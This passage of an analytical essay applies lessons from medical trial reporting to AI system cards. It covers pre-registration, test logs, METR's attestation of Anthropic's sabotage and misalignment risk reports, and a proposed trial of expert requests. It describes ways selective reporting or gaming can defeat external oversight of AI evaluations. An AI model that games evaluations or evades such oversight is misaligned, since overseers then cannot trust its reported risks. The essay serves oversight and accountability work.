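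These reasons can justify withholding a detail, but they seldom justify hiding that something is missing. A developer could write: "We ran five tests and describe three. We withhold the other two because their topics could help an attacker." If the card described only the three tests, readers would not know that two results were missing and would not know to ask for an independent body to examine them.

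A scoring rule should not penalise developers for disclosing that they withheld tests. If a scorer counts the two withheld tests as missing items, a card that discloses them gets a lower completeness score than one that never mentions them. STREAM partly avoids this by giving credit for withheld details if an independent body attests to them.

METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret. A broader label, such as "internal training data", may solve this problem, but readers still don't have the evidence. In November, they knew that most of the best evidence was missing but could not check the conclusion that depended on it.

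### Registering tests in advance

COMPare was possible because researchers had publicly committed to their outcomes. AI developers could do the same by registering each planned test, along with the model version, the elicitation method, the number of runs and the score that would indicate danger. Anyone could later compare these entries with the system card and see which tests were missing or had changed thresholds.

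STREAM partly addresses this by requiring cards to state whether the developer registered in advance which results would have overturned its conclusion. But readers must take the developer's word for this unless the registration is public or an outside body holds a copy.

Registration dates are also weaker evidence for AI tests than for trials. Recruiting and following up patients often takes months or years, so a registry entry made before the first patient enrolled is good evidence that the researchers had not seen the results. A developer can run a multiple-choice test in hours, look at the score and then register the test. Registering before the end of training would make this harder, but developers can also test unfinished versions of a model.

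Developers also need room to change their plans, for instance when someone finds a better way to bring out a model's abilities. A register could allow dated amendments, as trial registers do. If a plan is too sensitive to publish, the developer could deposit it with an outside body. The developer could also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file, which anyone with the file could later use to confirm that it hasn't changed.

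Someone still has to make the comparison and be able to act on it. Most of the trials in COMPare departed from their public commitments even though anyone could have checked, and journals rejected most of the letters that pointed this out.

### Keeping a log of every test

A log of test runs would make selective reporting easier to detect because it includes unplanned tests, which a register of a developer's plans leaves out. Suppose that a dangerous model scores below the danger threshold in 30% of runs. If the runs are independent, a developer who runs the test five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one score below the threshold. A system card that reported only that score would mislead readers, even though the score was real.

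STREAM requires reports to state the number of runs, but readers can check that number only against a log. There is some reason to check, since McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tested several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. The research covered general capabilities, but they warn that the same could happen with safety tests.

The main limit of a log is that someone has to search it, as the incident with Opus 4.6 shows. After finding the incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed these. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. An outside reviewer could not read even the flagged transcripts by hand, and would have to check a sample or trust a model, perhaps one from the company under review.

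A developer could also leave runs out of the log. This is harder if the test software records every run automatically and sends a copy to someone outside the company, but the developer could still run tests with other software.

### Third-party attestation

McCaslin and colleagues propose third-party attestation for details that are too sensitive to publish. The developer would give these details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and include that body's statement in the card. A useful statement would include what the body saw, what it concluded and whether any redacted information mattered to that conclusion.

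METR already publishes statements of this kind, though in its own reports. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no additional redacted information from these companies was important to its conclusions, except where noted. For its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received non-public evidence and also reviewed the redactions in the public version. Readers of these reports therefore know that someone outside the company has seen the redacted text.

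The value of an attestation depends on its terms. The October 2026 review of the misalignment section relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, so it could not have found a fact that the company had also left out of that report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It did not, and it redacted nothing, but when a developer holds a veto, readers may see only the reviews it accepts. In November, METR had much more access and sole control over its conclusions, though Anthropic could decline individual requests for information and redact anything non-public.

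An attester may also fail to notice that a developer is deceiving it. After its first review of this kind, the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust against a developer that tried to game the process.

Gyges (2026) goes further in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, but it accepted free use of the company's models.

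METR has nevertheless published conclusions that Anthropic probably did not welcome. Its May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. An updated version (METR, 2026) took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. This resembles the expert check at *BMJ Open*, where authors added missing items when specifically asked. But an editor can reject a paper, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's permission for access. Gyges is right about that weakness, even if METR's staff are entirely impartial.

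### Access for regulators

Where the law allows, a regulator can demand the developer's test log, compare it with the card and penalise false statements. The detailed reports that developers must send to the EU's AI Office are the nearest official equivalent of clinical study reports.

This may not help other readers, because a regulator can make a well-informed decision while the public record stays incomplete. In medicine, regulators already had the study reports that Wieseler and colleagues examined, while doctors had to rely on much less complete journal articles.

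A regulator could narrow this gap without publishing confidential details. For each card, it could state how many relevant tests the developer reported confidentially, how many of them the card describes, and whether the missing ones would change the card's conclusions. If the confidential report lists twelve tests and the card describes nine, readers would learn that three are missing but not what they contained. This would work only if the confidential report is complete, so the regulator would sometimes have to check it against the original test logs.

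## Which biomedical findings carry over to system cards

Two findings from medicine will probably carry over to system cards: adopting a checklist changes little by itself, and a completed checklist reveals little about a document unless someone compares the two. Specific requests from an expert will probably work when a developer has overlooked an item, but less well when the developer is withholding it. Automated checkers probably won't have the same trouble with missing items that they have in trial reports. The trials of reminders to peer reviewers do not carry over, because system cards have no peer reviewers.

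AI research conferences are a useful intermediate case between medicine and system cards. Their authors test AI models, as system card writers do, and some work for the same companies. But as in medicine, there are thousands of authors, and the organisers can reject a paper.

### Adopting a checklist

There is only weak evidence that endorsing CONSORT causes fuller reporting, and requesting a completed ARRIVE form did little to improve reporting. Authors could ignore either guideline and still publish.

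Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, found something similar at five leading AI conferences. They used a language model to check 52,328 experimental papers from 2014 to 2024 for seven items, such as a link to the code and a description of the hardware. The share of papers with at least five of the items rose from 8% to 43%, but the improvement began before the conferences introduced checklists or, in one case, an optional statement. They compared the yearly rate of improvement before and after that point for each item at each conference. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, slightly fewer than expected by chance. At NeurIPS, which introduced the first of these checklists in 2019, it was faster for five of the seven items, but a result at least that good would happen by chance 23% of the time.

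This comparison can miss a gain that happens all at once. If reporting of an item jumped from 30% to 50% in the year a checklist arrived and then stayed there, the later rate of improvement would be zero, and the checklist would appear to have failed. *Reproducibility in NLP* (Magnusson, Smith and Dodge, 2023) describes roughly this pattern at conferences on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Eight of ten items were more common after these conferences introduced a checklist in 2020 than in a sample of 50 papers from 2018, and the rates then barely changed for a year. The true gain was probably smaller, because the later figures are submitting authors' own checklist answers, while researchers checked the 2018 papers by hand.

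Hardware was the clear exception in the study by Coakley and colleagues. Its reporting improved faster at all five conferences after the checklists were introduced. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing hardware rose by 0.8 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 11.7 points a year after it. Like the husbandry item in the ARRIVE trial, hardware is easy to describe and seldom embarrassing to disclose. A developer that adopts STREAM may likewise start by reporting the number of questions in each test and leave elicitation for later.

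The main reason to doubt that this finding carries over is that a journal adopts a checklist for other people to follow, whereas a developer's own employees write its system card. In California, a promise in the developer's safety framework also has legal force. A specific promise to follow STREAM could therefore achieve more than a journal's endorsement. Vaguer promises have a worse record. Google had signed the Seoul commitments on transparency, yet it released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before publishing the card. The finding probably applies to general commitments like these, but less certainly to a promise to follow a named checklist in a binding framework.

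### Completed forms

Medical authors have ticked checklist items that their papers did not adequately report, and editors have missed the errors because nobody compared the checklist with the paper. The same could happen when an AI developer fills in a checklist and posts it beside its system card.

The conferences had similar problems. In *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020) describe the first full use of the NeurIPS checklist, which they based partly on the Nature journals' form. About 40% of authors said they had supplied their code with the submission, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those submissions. Some of the unconfirmed claims may have been true, since reviewers could have overlooked the code. Only 34% of reviewers found the checklist answers useful for judging the paper. Pineau and colleagues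 leave open how accurate the other answers were and whether the checklist improved the papers.

At the language conferences, 664 of 10,405 submissions had "yes" for every checklist item. Submissions with more "yes" answers were generally more likely to be accepted, but these 664 had an acceptance rate 3 to 10 percentage points below average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked everything to get through the form quickly.

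They recommended publishing the answers to make authors more accountable. EMNLP, one of the conferences they had studied, did this in 2025, and *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) examined 3,214 of the published forms. Of the 1,809 forms in the main track, 281 (15.5%) contained contradictory answers, such as that the work involved no datasets or similar materials but that the paper documented them. About 45% of the explanations for a "no" were empty or no more than ten words long, though a short explanation can be adequate. The study shows that many authors were careless even when anyone could read their answers, but without a comparison with unpublished forms, it cannot show whether publication made authors more careful.

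Jinnath and Zhao found that some authors cited their "Limitations" section as a discussion of risks when it covered only technical details. A developer could make the same mistake by citing a page that mentions elicitation but doesn't describe it. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically check whether the sections cited to support a "yes" answered the question.

This finding is likely to carry over to system cards, with more certainty than any of the others. A developer can sincerely believe that two vague sentences describe its elicitation, and readers can't tell from the tick whether they would agree. Plainly false ticks may be rarer, because AI companies have more to lose from a false answer than most conference authors. Their lawyers may read the form before publication, and a materially false statement about catastrophic risk is illegal in California.

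NeurIPS now rejects papers without its checklist before review, according to the instructions reproduced in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), a paper on another subject. Those instructions allow the answer "NA" both when a question does not apply and when the information is not available. A developer could use such an answer to obscure a gap, which is another reason to have separate answers for the two cases.

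Even an accurate form covers only what the document reports. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) argues that the NeurIPS checklist "verifies intention, not execution", because someone who invented a result could fill it in just as easily.

### Specific requests from an expert

When an expert at *BMJ Open* asked authors for specific missing items, the authors added most of them. They usually had the information, and the requests came with an editor's decision on their paper. Developers also have the information to fill many gaps in their system cards, such as how many questions a test contained and which people took it, but nobody with the power to stop publication is asking them for it.

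Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues came close to trying this kind of check on AI developers in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). In 2023, the team had scored ten developers on 100 indicators using public information, and the average score was 37. For the next edition, about six months later, the team asked developers to report on each of the same indicators, then scored their answers, sent them the scores, and discussed the gaps with them. The average rose to 58.

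Some of the increase could be due to information the team overlooked in 2023, or to changes in which companies took part. But developers also published new information, which alone added 14.2 points to the average. There was no comparison group, and five of the 19 developers the team contacted did not take part, so the effect of the requests is unknown. It probably varied a great deal, since among the eight developers in both editions, AI21 Labs gained 50 points and OpenAI gained one.

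Changes in disclosure also depended on the kind of information. Six companies disclosed new information about how much computing power they had used, but the share of points that developers earned for giving outsiders access to training data fell from 20% to 7%. The change in companies may explain part of that drop. Bommasani and colleagues attribute the secrecy about data to legal risk, since the data may include copyrighted, private or illegal material.

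Specific requests are therefore likely to help with items that a developer overlooked, but they probably will not help with items it left out on purpose. Third-party attestation is more promising for those.

A developer's response to a request for missing information can help show whether the omission was an oversight or deliberate, which an expert may not be able to tell beforehand. A company that is withholding something has to refuse, give a reason or ignore the request, and outsiders can then draw their own conclusions.

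Like AI developers, drug companies report tests of products they sell, and they were more likely than universities to post trial results on time when the law required it. Coakley and colleagues found no systematic difference in reporting between conference papers with an industry author and purely academic ones; those with an industry author had the higher reporting rate in 200 of 378 comparisons. However, companies choose which research to submit to a conference and can withhold commercially sensitive work. A system card describes the product itself, so a company has more reason to leave out unfavourable details.

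### Reminders to reviewers

In medicine, emailing peer reviewers a list of ten items barely changed the published papers. This finding does not carry over to system cards, because they have no volunteer reviewers working for an editor. Developers sometimes give drafts or internal reports to outside evaluators such as METR. These evaluators have an agreed task and often much more time than a journal's reviewers, so such a list might be more useful to them.

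The failure probably happened because nobody was individually responsible for the list. The same could be true of the journalists, academics and officials who read a new system card, most of whom, unlike peer reviewers, haven't agreed to review it. A regulator that circulates a checklist among interested readers should therefore not expect it to help much.

### Automated checkers

In the medical studies, checkers were usually more reliable when they marked an item "reported" than when they marked it "missing", partly because the papers included most items. System cards can omit a much larger share of items.

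GPT-4o mini, for example, flagged 93% of the missing items in trial reports and wrongly flagged 23% of the reported ones. If it had the same rates on a card that lacked 45% of the items, as OpenAI's o3 card did for one test under STREAM, its verdicts would compare as follows:

| | Trial reports (26% of items missing) | System card (45% missing) |
|---|---|---|
| "Missing" verdicts that are right | 58% | 77% |
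| "Reported" verdicts that are right | 97% | 93% |

The gap between the two kinds of verdict would shrink from 39 percentage points to 16, although the checker had not changed.

The rates would probably change as well, because system cards are harder to check than trial reports. Developers also modify their tests between releases, so a checker that draws on the published version of a test may fill in details that no longer apply. The checklist may change too. CONSORT went 15 years between its last two versions, but McCaslin and colleagues call STREAM "version 1" and expect to update it as testing practices develop. Anyone relying on a checker would have to remeasure its accuracy after each major change.

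The medical accuracy figures therefore probably do not carry over to system cards. Language models may still overlook missing text in system cards, since AbsenceBench suggested that they do so in any kind of document, but a checker that has to answer a question about every item may avoid part of this problem.

### A few developers who publish repeatedly

Journals deal with thousands of authors, many of whom never submit again, whereas a small number of companies write most of the system cards for frontier models, often several a year. This makes expert checking much more practical for system cards. The expert at *BMJ Open* needed about 11 minutes per item. A card with ten multiple-choice tests, each with a human baseline, requires 155 judgements under STREAM (15 for each test and five for the card as a whole). At that rate, checking the card would take about 28 hours. Thirty such cards a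 year would take about 850 hours, or roughly half of one person's working time, whereas the animal studies at *PLOS ONE* alone would need about four people.

A request may also have a lasting effect, because the same staff are likely to write the developer's next card. The medical trials followed single manuscripts, so they could not measure this. But companies can stop disclosing something, as AI21 Labs did with the carbon emissions of its training. Full-time staff may also still lack time. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies produce their reports on aggressive commercial schedules, with many teams working under pressure.

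Another advantage is that anyone can compare rival companies' cards. If one company describes the people in its human baseline, its competitors will find it harder to argue that such a description is impossible. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* found many differences of this kind in what companies disclosed, among only three cards.

There is some evidence that companies respond when outsiders compare them by name. Bommasani and colleagues cite an audit that reported large differences in accuracy between demographic groups in three companies' face analysis systems. A year later, those companies had reduced the differences considerably, while two companies not included in the first audit had differences as large as those it had reported. However, the audit measured errors rather than disclosure, and the companies were not a random sample.

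Comparing companies may do more to discourage very poor disclosure than to encourage excellent disclosure. Wan and colleagues found that five of the largest companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored in the middle of the 2025 Transparency Index. They suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one.

Developers can also revise a card after release, whereas journal articles seldom change. A company can fix an omission within days of a request. But it can also release a model with few details in the card and add them once public attention has moved on, or delete information without announcing it. Anyone who scores a card should therefore record what the developer had disclosed on the day of release.

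### A direct test

No published trial appears to have randomised requests for missing items in system cards. The obvious design would randomly assign developers to receive such requests or not, but there are too few of them. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% level, the number of developers needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of completeness scores within each group, and δ is the difference to detect. Assuming σ is 15 percentage points, detecting a gain of 10 points requires about 35 developers per group, or 70 in all, and detecting a gain of 18 points, as large as the one at *BMJ Open*, requires about 22 in all. The Transparency Index covered only 13 companies, and fewer than that publish detailed results of chemical and biological tests.

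Using several cards from each developer would not solve the problem. A company that received requests about one card would probably remember them when writing the next, so its later cards could not serve as a comparison.

A better design would randomise the missing items within each card:

1. When a card comes out, the researchers save a copy and ask the developer to complete the STREAM checklist for it. Two trained readers score the card independently and agree on a list of missing items.
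2. A computer randomly selects half of the missing items on each card. An expert sends the developer a specific request for each of these, with an example of good reporting. The developer can add the item to the card or decline and give a reason.
3. After 60 days, readers who do not know which items the expert requested score the current version of the card.
4. The expert then sends the remaining requests, so that the study only delays them.

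As at *BMJ Open*, all developers would see the whole checklist, and only the specific requests would differ between the two halves. The researchers could compare the developers' completed forms with the readers' scores to measure how accurate the forms are. They should count refusals with a reason separately, because readers learn more from them than from items omitted without comment.

If the study included 12 cards with ten missing items each, it would cover 120 items, half of them requested. If developers then added 50% of the requested items and 20% of the others, the difference would be 30 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 14 to 46 if the items are independent. The design can therefore detect a large effect with far fewer cards than a trial that randomises developers.

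The items would not be fully independent, however. A developer asked for the number of people in its human baseline may also add how it recruited them, even if the expert did not ask for that. This would make the requests look less effective than they are. The researchers could reduce the problem by randomising whole groups of related criteria, but they would then have fewer units to compare and a wider interval.

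More items cannot make up for the small number of companies. The 12 cards might come from only five developers, and if two added everything and three ignored every request, the average would be a poor guide to how a sixth would respond. The researchers should publish the results for each developer separately. This limitation matters less to a regulator than to a medical journal, because a regulator may deal with the same five companies for years, while a journal wants to know how future authors will behave, and most of them were not in the trial.

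The study would also test only requests that developers can ignore. A regulator that can demand missing information could use the same design, choosing at random which items to demand first. Comparing the results of the two versions would give a rough idea of how much the lack of an editor matters.
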